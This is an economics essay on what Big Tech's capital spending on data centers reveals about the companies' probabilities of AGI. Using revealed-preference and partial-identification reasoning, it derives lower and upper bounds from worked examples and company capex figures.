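# Bounds on beliefs about AGI implied by AI investment

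## Why the same spending is consistent with many beliefs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Forecasts of its arrival differ by decades, and many commentators have looked for a better guide in the accounts of the companies that build AI. These companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers, which is evidence of what they expect. But under assumptions that an outsider can defend, the spending narrows a company's probability of AGI only to a range. Finding that range means working out which probabilities, or which arrival dates, would make the spending a sensible choice.

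The spending discussed here is capital expenditure (capex), which is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle account for most of the capex on AI. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts their combined capex at $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, with about $755 billion forecast for 2026. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and all five companies' offices. According to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), most of the big technology firms' capex goes into very large data centers, servers, networking equipment and the specialized chips that train and run AI models. Apple, unlike the other big technology firms, has had no comparable jump in spending.

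People who infer beliefs from corporate behavior have reached very different conclusions. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cited the conduct of Alphabet's management and the comparatively low valuations of AI companies as evidence that informed insiders thought AGI by 2043 was unlikely. Once the building boom was under way, the investor David Cahn argued the opposite in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, writing that only AGI could justify the investments then proposed. The facts had changed in between, so the two readings do not strictly contradict each other. But both infer beliefs directly from money, and that inference needs more support than either provides.

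### What a choice reveals

Economists use the term revealed preference for the general method of inferring what someone wants or believes from what they chose over the available alternatives. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 with a thought experiment about a shopper. If you observe what one person buys at many different prices and incomes, you can rule out some of what the person would buy at others. The shopper knows what the goods are, so the purchases reflect only tastes and budget. An investor's purchase of a data center also reflects expectations, because the investor doesn't know what it will earn.

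In a hypothetical example, a data center costs $10 billion. It returns $30 billion in today's money if AGI arrives before the equipment wears out, and $5 billion otherwise. The owner therefore gains $20 billion if AGI arrives in time and loses $5 billion if it doesn't. The owner's probability that AGI arrives in time is *p*.

A bold firm cares only about the average result, so it builds if 20*p* is at least 5(1 − *p*), which means *p* is at least 20%. A cautious firm treats each dollar lost as if it were three, so it builds if 20*p* is at least 15(1 − *p*), which means *p* is at least about 43%. If the bold firm doubts that AGI is near and puts *p* at 25%, while the cautious firm is fairly confident and puts *p* at 60%, both build identical data centers even though their estimates differ by 35 percentage points.

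An outsider who knows only that the owner is either bold or cautious can conclude that *p* is at least 20%. Assuming the owner is cautious would raise that bound to 43%, which is wrong for the doubtful firm.

Differences in payoffs can make beliefs even harder to infer than differences in attitudes to risk. Suppose another bold firm has a better cloud-computing business, so that the same data center returns $12 billion without AGI. This firm would profit either way, so it builds at any *p*, including zero, and an outsider can't infer anything about its belief from that decision. Constraints can also hide a belief. A firm that puts *p* at 90% might want five data centers but have electricity for only one. Apple's restraint is just as hard to interpret. Apple may doubt that AGI is coming, or it may expect to earn less from a data center than Amazon, whose business includes renting out computing.

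In *Measuring Expectations*, the economist Charles Manski (2004) found the same problem in a setting with much better data, the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers in experiments often offer half, which experimental economists had taken as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski imagines six types of proposer, who combine two sets of preferences (purely selfish, or equally concerned for both players) with three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half, but two of those four are purely selfish and do so only because they expect the other player to refuse anything much lower. The offer alone therefore doesn't show whether the proposer cares about fairness.

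Researchers have usually assumed that people hold particular expectations, typically correct ones, and then inferred their preferences from their choices. Anyone who infers AGI beliefs from capex does the reverse, assuming the preferences and payoffs in order to infer the expectations. In a later article in *Theory and Decision*, Manski makes a weaker assumption, that decision-makers may hold any expectations within a plausible set, and shows that their choices can then reveal very little about their preferences. For example, if a researcher can hardly ever tell whether commuters expected car or public transit to be faster, their choices between the two generally leave the range of possible preferences unbounded. The cloud business in the example above raises the same problem in reverse, because an outsider who cannot tell whether a data center loses money without AGI cannot put any lower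 bound on the owner's *p*.

### Bounds instead of a single answer

Manski has worked since the late 1980s on partial identification, where the data and assumptions narrow an unknown quantity to a set of values but not to one value. The standard introductory example is a survey with missing answers.

A researcher asks 100 people a yes-or-no question. Eighty answer, and 40 of them say yes. What share of all 100 would say yes? If all 20 silent people would have said no, the share is 40%. If all 20 would have said yes, it is 60%. In symbols, the share is

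0.5 × 0.8 + *m* × 0.2,

where 0.5 is the yes share among those who answered, 0.8 is the fraction who answered, and *m* is the unknown yes share among the silent. The data say nothing about *m*, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the total lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

The range from 40% to 60% is the identified set, meaning all the values of the unknown quantity that are consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. Its ends are sharp bounds, the narrowest that the data and assumptions justify. Reporting a range of 30% to 70% would be correct but needlessly vague, and narrowing it to 45% to 55% would exclude values that might be true. Nothing in the survey makes 50% more likely than 41%.

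A bigger survey would not narrow the range, because the range's width equals the share of missing answers. If a fifth of 100,000 people don't answer, the range is still 20 points wide. A larger sample reduces sampling error, but only better data or further assumptions can reduce the uncertainty from missing answers.

The danger with assumptions is that they are easy to make. If the researcher assumes that silent people are no more inclined to say yes than those who answered, then at most half of the 20 would say yes, and the range shrinks to 40–50%. If the researcher assumes instead that the silent are exactly like the others, which statisticians call "missing at random", the answer is exactly 50%. This is the most precise of the three results, but it rests on a claim about people who didn't answer, and the 80 completed forms could never show that claim to be false.

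Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, called this tradeoff the law of decreasing credibility. Stronger assumptions give a narrower range but make it less believable. The law does not determine how much a researcher should assume, and there are many options between assuming nothing and assuming enough to get a single answer.

Manski's most recent account, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), addresses philosophers of science, who call it underdetermination when several theories fit the same evidence. He advises researchers to find out first what they can conclude from the data under weak and highly credible assumptions, and then what stronger assumptions would add. He objects to the common habit of picking one of the theories that fit, whether because it is the simplest or because an audience wants a number, and calls the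 result "incredible certitude". One variety is "dueling certitudes", in which experts make contradictory predictions, each from their own assumptions. Arguments over what AI capex proves can easily take this form.

Not everyone accepts the advice. Manski quotes the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who reports that most thinkers see no reason to believe as little as they can when the evidence entitles them to believe more. The statistician William Cochran had a practical objection. He helped propose a worst-case treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, but later played it down because the ranges it produced were too wide to be useful. Manski replies that a wide range is itself a finding, and that people who disagree about the strong assumptions can still agree on what follows from the weak ones. Manski (2026), *Acceptance speech*, adds that false certainty does practical harm because it hides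 the value of research that would improve knowledge.

For capex, the reply seems right, within limits. Finding that the data center's owner puts *p* between 20% and 100% would settle few arguments about when AGI will arrive. But if the data center would lose money without AGI, the finding would show that the owner doesn't privately regard AGI as a fantasy.

### Investment as an implicit forecast

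*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct treatment of capital spending in the forecasting literature. It is a review from the research organization RAND, drafted mostly by language models and directed and checked by human researchers. Besides expert surveys, prediction markets and projections from computing power, it covers what it calls the market weight signal, which treats the big technology firms' investment as an implicit forecast. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were putting more than $300 billion a year into AI infrastructure, on expectations of transformative capabilities. The most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received roughly $500 million over a decade. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues conclude from this difference in scale that today's firms have "skin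 in the game" in a way that earlier enthusiasts did not.

Three caveats limit what AI spending shows about beliefs. The firms that invest the most often make the boldest claims about timelines, so their claims and their spending are not independent evidence. Firms may also spend out of fear that a competitor will reach transformative AI first, which could be catastrophic for those left behind. Finally, the money is concentrated in a few very large companies that have few comparably attractive places to invest it, so the totals may reflect market structure as much as anyone's beliefs about AGI.

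Fear of losing to a rival lowers the minimum belief that could explain the same data center. Suppose that a firm that does not build loses $10 billion if AGI arrives, because a rival takes its customers. Building then leaves the firm $30 billion better off with AGI, rather than $20 billion, so the bold firm builds at any *p* above about 14%, rather than 20%. A shortage of good alternatives also lowers the minimum, since a firm with nowhere better to put its cash will accept a lower return.

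Sarma and colleagues do not attach a probability or a range to the signal. They observe that two decision-makers who accept identical forecasts may reach different conclusions because their goals, options, constraints and tolerance for risk differ. Conversely, different forecasts lead to the same decision in the data center example.

Companies' optimism about AI doesn't show what they believe about AGI. In *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, Kalyani and Li (2026) measured the sentiment about AI that companies expressed on their quarterly earnings calls. They found that growth in capital spending among US public firms came entirely from the largest companies that were positive about AI. But an executive can be optimistic about AI because customers are renting more servers this quarter, and that kind of optimism is compatible with almost any view of AGI.

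Bond yields, like investment spending, are consistent with many beliefs about AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bond yields around 30 dates on which leading AI companies released major models. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model, people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer later or to be dead, so either expectation raises interest rates. The fall in yields could therefore mean that investors lowered their forecast of annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or that they lowered their estimate of the annual probability of an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. In other models, yields can fall even when investors expect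 faster growth, for instance because the gains from AI go to wealthy households that save more. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but they cannot tell from their data which of these explanations is right.

Searches of preprints and the wider web in December 2026 found no study that reports an identified set of AGI beliefs from capex. Wachter and Wachter come closest. They fit a model to the investment figures, but they assume a near-term probability of further AI booms instead of deriving bounds on it. A LessWrong post, *The biggest bet in history*, calculates that the chips and buildings bought from 2024 through 2027 must earn about $667 billion a year in gross profit to pay for themselves. Inferring a belief about AGI from that figure also requires an estimate of how much of the profit could come without AGI. Cahn asks readers to imagine a "market-implied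 AGI probability" that depends on total data center capex, but does not compute one. Capex determines such a probability only once the payoffs, attitudes to risk and constraints are specified.

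## Choosing the event, the decision-maker and the spending to explain

A claim such as "Big Tech's spending shows that AGI is coming" is ambiguous. It could describe the beliefs of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, or those of Alphabet's lenders. They might expect AGI itself or just a great deal of revenue. The spending could also be money that a company committed years ago, when its executives believed something else. An analyst has to settle these points before calculating anything, because each can change the answer.

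### AGI or revenue

A data center pays for itself if it earns enough revenue, whether or not that revenue comes from AGI. Capex is therefore direct evidence only of the revenue a company expects. Using it as evidence about AGI requires a further claim about how that revenue depends on AGI.

AGI could arrive and the owner of a data center might still not profit, for instance if several rivals build it at once and compete prices down to cost. A company could also earn back its investment from coding assistants, better-targeted advertising and ordinary cloud computing, all of which fall well short of AGI.

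Amazon defends its spending by pointing to revenue. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reported that chief executive Andy Jassy expects sales at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, to grow 40% in each of the next two years. He also expects AWS's annual revenue to exceed $1 trillion within five to ten years. According to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026), AWS's sales were running at $184 billion a year. From that base, AWS would reach $1 trillion in five years if it grew about 40% a year, or in ten years if it grew about 18% a year. Jassy's forecast covers both rates, and spending that anticipates the slower one looks much less like a bet on AGI.

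In *Follow the CAPEX*, the technology investor Fitzgerald (2026) counted the mentions of "superintelligence" on the companies' October earnings calls and found none from Amazon or Google. This is weak evidence of what their executives believe, since shareholders mostly want to hear about sales. Meta (2026) did quote Zuckerberg in its third-quarter results on progress toward "personal superintelligence for everyone". But that phrase describes something Meta hopes to offer its users, and Meta might declare success with a product that cannot do most people's jobs. When it announced its 2026 budget, Meta (2026) attributed the growth in capex to both its Superintelligence Labs and its core business, without saying how much was for each.

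A little probability theory shows how much the extra claim matters. Let *S* be the event that a data center pays for itself and *A* the event that AGI arrives within its working life, which has probability *p*. Then

P(*S*) = P(*S* | *A*) × *p* + P(*S* | not *A*) × (1 − *p*),

where the vertical bar means "given". As an illustration, suppose the decision to build shows that the owner puts P(*S*) at 40% or more. If the owner thinks the data center has an 85% chance of paying for itself with AGI and a 25% chance without it, then *p* must be at least 25%. If the owner thinks the chance without AGI is already 40%, then *p* could be zero. The evidence about *S* is the same in both cases.

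The simplest approach is to keep AGI as the event and count revenue among the payoffs. Then *p* is the decision-maker's probability that somebody, not necessarily the owner, builds AGI within the asset's working life. The owner's earnings in that case are a separate unknown.

### Whose belief

A company's chief executive, directors, shareholders and lenders may hold different beliefs about AGI, and they don't all share the same gains and losses.

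Zuckerberg and Meta's other shareholders could have very different beliefs. Meta plans to issue non-voting shares to raise cash and protect Zuckerberg's control, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). Suppose Zuckerberg puts *p* at 50% and most outside shareholders put it at 10%. Meta is considering the $10 billion data center from the earlier example, which a bold firm builds only if *p* is at least 20%. Zuckerberg builds it, and the shareholders who object can't outvote him, so they can only sell their shares. An outsider could infer that Zuckerberg's *p* is at least 20% but would learn nothing about the other shareholders' *p*. Even the people who buy the new shares might be skeptics who found the price low enough.

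Share prices don't clearly show what shareholders think of AI spending either. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reported that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its third-quarter results, erasing $500 billion of market value. Investors may have been rejecting the AI spending, or they may have been reacting to slower growth in Google's search business, which the same results showed. Microsoft was also spending heavily, and its shares rose about 4% after its results.

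Lenders need to believe even less. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock in the quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). The new stockholders will share in any gains from AGI, but the noteholders will receive the same interest with or without it, so they only have to believe that Alphabet can pay. Its advertising business may be enough to convince them. According to its quarterly report, Alphabet has also promised $98.5 billion in backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). If the tenants of those data centers stop paying, Alphabet pays, so a bank that lends against one of the buildings can rely on Alphabet's credit without having an opinion about AI.

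Customers can also take on part of the bet. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported $678 billion in contracted revenue from business customers that it had not yet received, up 84% in a year. Excluding OpenAI, the growth was 25%. If OpenAI signs a firm contract for computing, Microsoft has to believe that OpenAI will pay, and OpenAI may be the one betting on AGI.

The most useful person to study is whoever controls the purchase in practice. At Meta that is Zuckerberg. At the other companies it is probably the senior executives, with the board's consent. A director may vote for a budget because they trust the chief executive, without having any view on AGI. "Amazon's *p*" is shorthand for the belief of the people who decide on Amazon's spending.

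### What the companies have spent and plan to spend

The table gives capex in billions of dollars. The figures through 2025 come from Wachter and Wachter, and those for 2026 are the companies' own guidance, which Fitzgerald compiled at the end of October 2026.

| Company | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
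| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Four-firm total | 150 | 219 | 360 | 720–740 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | not in this compilation |
| Five-firm total | 155 | 226 | 381 | |

The four firms therefore planned to spend about twice as much in 2026 as in 2025. Comparing their guidance with the five-firm total for 2025 would understate the increase, because that total includes Oracle.

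The companies have described their 2027 spending plans without giving dollar figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Microsoft said in July that capex would grow in its 2027 fiscal year, but that year ends in June 2027. Wachter and Wachter cite Meta's stated intention to keep increasing investment and note that Oracle had arranged $50 billion of financing for its next round of building.

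Outsiders have estimated the missing numbers. Wachter and Wachter estimate spending of $1.09 trillion for the five firms in 2027, while Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, quotes an S&P Global analyst's figure of $1.2 trillion for technology infrastructure as a whole. Both figures forecast decisions the companies may not have made yet, so they are poor evidence of what the companies believe.

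### What the totals include and leave out

The totals include warehouses and offices, as well as Amazon's spending on robots and satellites. In the third quarter, AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in capex, or about 65%, and AWS also runs a lot of software that doesn't use AI. A single server may be used for both AI and conventional computing, because Microsoft's customers build products that combine them.

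An outsider can put rough bounds on the AI share. The four firms' capex was $150 billion in 2022, before the boom. If between zero and $150 billion of their 2026 capex is unrelated to AI, their AI capex is between $570 billion and $740 billion. This range is only illustrative, and its lower end is too high if their non-AI capex exceeds $150 billion that year.

Leases complicate capex figures further. Accountants treat a finance lease much like a purchase, because the tenant takes on most of the benefits and costs of owning the asset. An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent. Microsoft includes finance leases in its capex but not operating leases. In July it lengthened the estimated life of its buildings, which turned many future finance leases into operating leases. As a result, it adjusted its 2026 capex forecast to about $175 billion, and said its investment plans were otherwise unchanged.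 The adjustment therefore reflected a change in accounting rather than a loss of confidence in AI.

Meta's definition differs again, adding the principal it repays on finance leases to its purchases of equipment. Published figures can differ even for a single company. D'Innocenzio puts Amazon's 2025 capex at $128 billion and Wachter and Wachter put it at $132 billion, possibly because some counts subtract incentives and proceeds from asset sales.

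Fiscal years distort the growth rates. The table's 2025 figure for Microsoft covers the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, but the company's 2026 guidance covers the calendar year, so the midpoints of the two periods are 18 months apart instead of 12. The 2025 figure leaves out the $34.9 billion that Microsoft spent from July through September 2025, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). Part of the apparent jump from $65 billion to $170 billion comes from the extra six months. Higher component prices also raise capex without adding computing power.

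Companies can also use data centers that they don't own. CoreWeave and several similar firms build data centers and sell the computing to bigger companies, which record the payments as operating expenses. Wachter and Wachter estimate that four of these firms and xAI spent about $17 billion on capex in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025, none of which is in the five-firm totals. Meta will contribute 20%, or about $8 billion, of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will later rent the buildings.

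Whether such omissions matter depends on the purpose. An economist measuring the country's total investment in AI should include all the spending, but one inferring a single company's belief should count only what that company stands to lose. For example, Oracle's capex excludes chips that its customers supply, which is right for inferring Oracle's belief because Oracle loses nothing if those chips turn out to be worthless.

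The largest number in the accounts is Alphabet's $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, more than four times its planned capex for the year. They cover chips, servers, electricity and video rights, and some run past 2031. The chips and servers that Alphabet keeps for its own use will become capex when they arrive, so adding the commitments to future capex would count that hardware twice. The electricity will be an operating cost, and the video rights have no obvious connection to AGI. Alphabet had also signed $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that had not yet started.

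### Decisions that were still open

A payment is evidence of what someone believed when they could still have refused to make it. In the earlier example, where the $10 billion data center returns $30 billion with AGI and $5 billion without it, the bold firm's 20% threshold applies only before construction starts. Once the firm has spent $3 billion that it cannot recover, finishing costs another $7 billion and makes sense if *p* is at least 8%. After $5 billion, finishing makes sense at any *p*, because the building will return the remaining $5 billion even without AGI, so the firm's capex would be the same even if it had lost all confidence in AGI by then.

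Money owed under a binding contract is like money already paid, because the company can no longer decide whether to spend it. If the company can cancel for a fee, the relevant amount is what it would save by canceling. Alphabet's $924.4 billion in commitments is therefore evidence of what its executives believed when they signed each contract. The later payments will add little evidence unless Alphabet could have avoided them.

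Each year's capex results from both old and new decisions. By the end of September 2026, the four firms had spent more than $515 billion of the $720–740 billion they planned for the year. At most about $225 billion remained, and earlier contracts probably covered much of that.

The mixture differs between companies. An analyst asked Microsoft in July how it would protect itself if the industry had built too much. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, replied that chips make up most of the spending and have relatively short lead times, so that if demand changes "you just slow down". She added that Microsoft can change the timing of much of its construction. Hood had an obvious reason to stress flexibility, but about two-thirds of Microsoft's capex that quarter did go to short-lived assets, mainly chips. If Microsoft really can stop buying them at short notice, its latest capex is good evidence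 of its latest beliefs. The inference would be weaker for a company that had ordered its chips years ahead.

Changes in guidance are easier to date. Amazon planned to spend $200 billion in 2026 and raised the figure to $220 billion in July. The extra $20 billion reflects a choice made within a few months, although higher prices may explain some of it. Alphabet raised its guidance from $175–185 billion early in the year to $195–205 billion by July. Microsoft cut its guidance by $5 billion in October because suppliers were late delivering capacity, so the cut doesn't suggest that the company changed its mind about AI.

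New contracts would be even better evidence, but companies usually publish the total outstanding, not what they signed each quarter. A rise in that total can still give a minimum for new contracts. Wachter and Wachter report that Microsoft's leases that had not yet started came to $155.1 billion in December 2025 and $196.6 billion in March 2026, a rise of $41.5 billion. Any lease that started in between dropped out of the total, so unless Microsoft revised its estimates for older leases, it must have signed at least $41.5 billion of new ones in those three months. The rent is due over many years, so this sum isn't comparable with a quarter's capex. But it does show that Microsoft made a large commitment in a known period, when it could still have declined.

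## Deriving a lower and an upper bound from one spending decision

When people can choose how much to buy, we can learn from where they stop. Suppose a shopper drives past a supermarket to one ten minutes further away, where the same groceries cost $5 less. Avoiding ten minutes of driving must be worth at most $5 to this shopper, or $30 an hour. A third store is another ten minutes away and $2 cheaper still, but the shopper doesn't go there, so avoiding ten minutes of driving must be worth at least $2, or $12 an hour.

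In *Moment Inequalities and Their Application in Industrial Organization*, the economist Ariel Pakes describes a thesis by M. Katz that applied this reasoning to how families in Massachusetts chose stores. A standard model of store choice put the median cost of driving at $240 an hour, in a region where the median wage was $17. Comparing each family's store with nearer and farther ones, while allowing for unobserved differences between families, gave about $14. The comparisons needed far fewer assumptions because they didn't require a model of every basket a family might have bought at every store.

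The same reasoning works for a company's capex, with the probability of AGI in place of the cost of driving.

### The two inequalities

Suppose a firm can spend a little more or a little less. Like the bold firm in the earlier example, it is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average result. Let R_A be what the last dollar it spent will return if AGI arrives within the asset's life, and R_N what that dollar will return otherwise. Both are present values, meaning future earnings converted into today's money.

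The firm could have kept the dollar. Since it spent it, it must have expected at least a dollar back:

*p* × R_A + (1 − *p*) × R_N ≥ 1.

Subtracting R_N from both sides gives *p* × (R_A − R_N) ≥ 1 − R_N. If the dollar returns more with AGI than without it, dividing by the difference gives a lower bound:

*p* ≥ (1 − R_N) / (R_A − R_N).

The $10 billion data center from the earlier example returns $30 billion with AGI and $5 billion without it. R_A is therefore 3, R_N is 0.5, and the bound is 0.5/2.5, or 20%, as before. The returns should include any losses that the spending prevents, such as losing customers to a rival.

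The firm also chose not to spend the next dollar. Let r_A and r_N be what that dollar would have returned with and without AGI. The firm must have expected at most a dollar back, which gives an upper bound:

*p* ≤ (1 − r_N) / (r_A − r_N).

The next dollar usually returns less than the last one, because a firm builds its most promising projects first. Suppose the same firm turns down a second $10 billion data center that would return $20 billion with AGI and $4 billion without it. Then r_A is 2 and r_N is 0.4, so *p* is at most 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%. A firm that builds the first data center and turns down the second must put *p* between 20% and 37.5%.

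Both formulas assume that a dollar returns more than $1 with AGI and less than $1 without it. "A dollar" is shorthand for the smallest amount the firm could have added or cut, which might be a rack of chips or a whole building.

The lower bound is the firm's loss per dollar without AGI, divided by the sum of that loss and its gain per dollar with AGI. Poker players call this ratio "pot odds", and Peel (2016), in *Prospect risk, pot odds, and efficient drill or no-drill decision making*, recommends it to oil companies. A company that would lose $100 million on a dry well and gain $1 billion from a discovery breaks even if the chance of a discovery is 100/1,100, or about 9%. Oil companies can estimate the cost and the reward better than the chance, so Peel advises them to calculate the break-even chance and then judge only whether the well's chance is clearly higher. An outsider who sees the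 company drill can infer that it thinks the chance is at least 9%. This inference is harder with data centers, because the payoffs from AGI are about as uncertain as its arrival.

Medical researchers use the formula to work out when doctors should treat a patient without a firm diagnosis, although doctors have not widely adopted it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic rule, which is to treat if the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the harm of treating a healthy one. Substituting R_A − 1 for *B* and 1 − R_N for *H* turns this into the lower bound above. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the rule counts the same thing twice if doctors define the disease by the outcome that the treatment should prevent.

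An analyst of capex can make a similar mistake by estimating R_N from a company's sales forecast. R_N should describe only a world in which AGI doesn't arrive in time, so if the forecast already allows for some chance of AGI, the estimate will be too high.

### Using ranges of returns

An outsider can at best defend a range for each of the four returns, and then has to choose which end of each range to use.

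A higher return, with or without AGI, makes a dollar of spending more attractive at any given *p*, so the firm needs less confidence in AGI to spend it, and both formulas give a lower number. If *A* and *N* are the returns with and without AGI, the break-even probability is (1 − *N*)/(*A* − *N*). Its derivatives are −(1 − *N*)/(*A* − *N*)² with respect to *A* and −(*A* − 1)/(*A* − *N*)² with respect to *N*, and both are negative when *N* is below 1 and *A* is above 1.

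A lower bound is safe if it holds even at the highest plausible returns on the last dollar spent, and an upper bound is safe if it holds even at the lowest plausible returns on the next dollar.

The ranges in the following table are invented for illustration, and the percentages follow from them by arithmetic.

| | Return without AGI | Return with AGI | Break-even *p* at lowest returns | At midpoints | At highest returns |
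|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last dollar spent | 0.5 to 0.8 | 2 to 10 | 33.3% | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| Next dollar, not spent | 0.2 to 0.6 | 1.5 to 6 | 61.5% | 17.9% | 7.4% |

The safe lower bound on the firm's *p* is (1 − 0.8)/(10 − 0.8) = 0.2/9.2, or 2.2%. The safe upper bound is (1 − 0.2)/(1.5 − 0.2) = 0.8/1.3, or 61.5%. These bounds rule out an executive who thinks AGI has a 1% chance of arriving in time, and one who is almost sure that it will. Most people who argue about AGI would fall within them.

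Using the wrong end of a range can give a false bound. Using the lowest returns on the last dollar would give a lower bound of 33.3%. But the ranges also allow for true returns of 8 with AGI and 0.7 without it, and a firm with those returns would spend the dollar at any *p* above 4.1%.

An analyst who wanted a single figure could take the midpoint of every range, average the returns on the two dollars and assume that the result just breaks even. The average returns are 4.875 with AGI and 0.525 without it, so *p* would be 0.475/4.35, or 10.9%. This figure is more precise than the range of 59 percentage points only because the analyst chose midpoints, and nothing in the example makes a return of 6 more likely than a return of 3.

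*Bounding Preference Parameters under Different Assumptions About Beliefs* (Bellemare, Bissonnette and Kröger, 2010) used extreme payoffs in the same way in an experiment. Each "sender" had $6 and could keep it or invest all of it. The experimenters doubled any investment and gave it to a second player, who could return any amount. Of the 38 senders, 24 invested. The researchers wanted to know how far money and concern for the other player explained these choices, without assuming what the senders expected to get back. Investing could leave a sender anywhere from $12 better off to $12 worse off, and these two extremes gave the widest bounds.

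Bellemare and colleagues then assumed that senders expected to get back at least as much if they invested as if they didn't. This cut the worst case to a loss of $6 and narrowed the bounds. They checked the assumption by asking the senders what they expected, and every sender's answer was consistent with it. Anyone who narrows the range of returns on a data center should look for a similar check.

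The bounds also depend on whether the estimated return is for the last dollar spent or the average dollar. Dividing a company's total AI earnings by its total AI spending gives the average return, which is higher than the return on the last dollar if the best projects came first. In that case, a lower bound calculated from the average is still valid but looser, while an upper bound calculated the same way may be wrong because the average overstates what the next dollar would have earned. This makes the firm's decision not to spend more look like stronger evidence of doubt than it is.

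### Why models often give a single number

If a firm can adjust its spending in very small steps, the next dollar will return almost exactly what the last one did. The firm must then expect at least a dollar back and at most a dollar back, so the two inequalities become one equation:

*p* × R_A + (1 − *p*) × R_N = 1.

Economists call this a first-order condition. It holds at the best level of spending, where spending slightly more or less gains nothing. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) uses such a condition, in which owners install AI capacity until the cost of one more unit equals the present value of the dividends it adds. An outsider who knew both returns could solve the equation for *p*. With returns of 3 and 0.5, for example, *p* would be exactly 20%.

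Wachter and Wachter also use a first-order condition, but for booms in AI productivity rather than for AGI. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, describes their assumption as firms building data centers until another one would yield zero profit. Their equation contains both the probability of a boom and its size. Suppose a firm's spending makes sense only if it expects its capital to be 1.5 times as productive on average as it is now. A 50% chance of a doubling would be enough, and so would a 10% chance of a sixfold increase. Because different combinations can justify the same spending, the investment figures give a probability only if the size of the boom is already known or assumed.

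In the example with the table, the equation would narrow the range for *p* but not reduce it to a single value. If the two dollars have the same returns, those returns must lie within both sets of ranges, so they are between 2 and 6 with AGI and between 0.5 and 0.6 without it. The firm's *p* is then between 7.4% and 33.3%. A range remains only because the payoffs aren't known exactly. If a firm can fine-tune its spending, anyone who knew the payoffs could calculate its *p* exactly.

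The case for the narrower range depends on what the firm is buying. A firm can order chips in fairly small quantities, so the next chip probably earns about as much as the last. But the next data center campus might cost $20 billion and be on a much worse site. The wider range, from 2.2% to 61.5%, is safer because it allows for a large drop in returns between the last project and the next.

Cash machines are a cheaper example of equipment that firms buy in whole units. In *Moment Inequalities and Their Application*, Pakes, Porter and colleagues (2014) used data on 291 Massachusetts banks to estimate the average cost of installing and running one machine. They assumed each bank expected its last machine to bring in more than it cost, and one more machine to bring in less than it cost. They used a separate model of the banking market to estimate the revenue each bank would have earned with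 one machine more or one fewer. They estimated that the average cost was between $24,452 and $25,283.

That range is only about 3% wide because the study had good estimates of the payoffs, which an outsider studying AI capex lacks. Banks can't buy half a machine, but this hardly widened the range. Purchases made in whole units can still give narrow bounds if the payoffs are known and the next unit earns nearly as much as the last.

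Pakes and colleagues also treated the number of machines as continuously adjustable. They averaged the two conditions into a single first-order condition, which gave a cost of $28,528, well outside the range. Sampling error might explain the gap, because the margins of error overlap, and the single estimate also left out banks with no machines. But the single estimate's margin of error was about as wide as the range's, so the stronger assumption did not improve statistical precision.

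### When a bound disappears

The lower bound falls to zero if the last dollar might have paid for itself without AGI, as it did for the firm with the better cloud business. In the example with the table, raising the top of the range for R_N from 0.8 to 0.9 halves the bound to 1.1%, and raising it to 1 reduces the bound to zero.

The lower bound also shrinks if the payoff from AGI might be enormous. If the last dollar could return $100 with AGI, the firm needs a *p* of only 0.2% to spend it. If it could return $1,000, the firm needs only 0.02%. An analyst who sets no limit on the profits from AGI therefore can't infer a useful minimum for *p* from capex, however large. Arguing that AGI would be worth almost unlimited sums thus weakens the argument that today's spending proves companies expect it soon.

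The upper bound rises to 100% if the next dollar might lose money even with AGI, for instance because rivals would compete away the profits. In the example, this happens if the range for r_A starts at 1 instead of 1.5. The return without AGI has less effect, since the upper bound rises only to 1/1.5, or 67%, even if that return might be zero. The upper bound also disappears if the firm wanted to spend more but couldn't get the electricity or the money.

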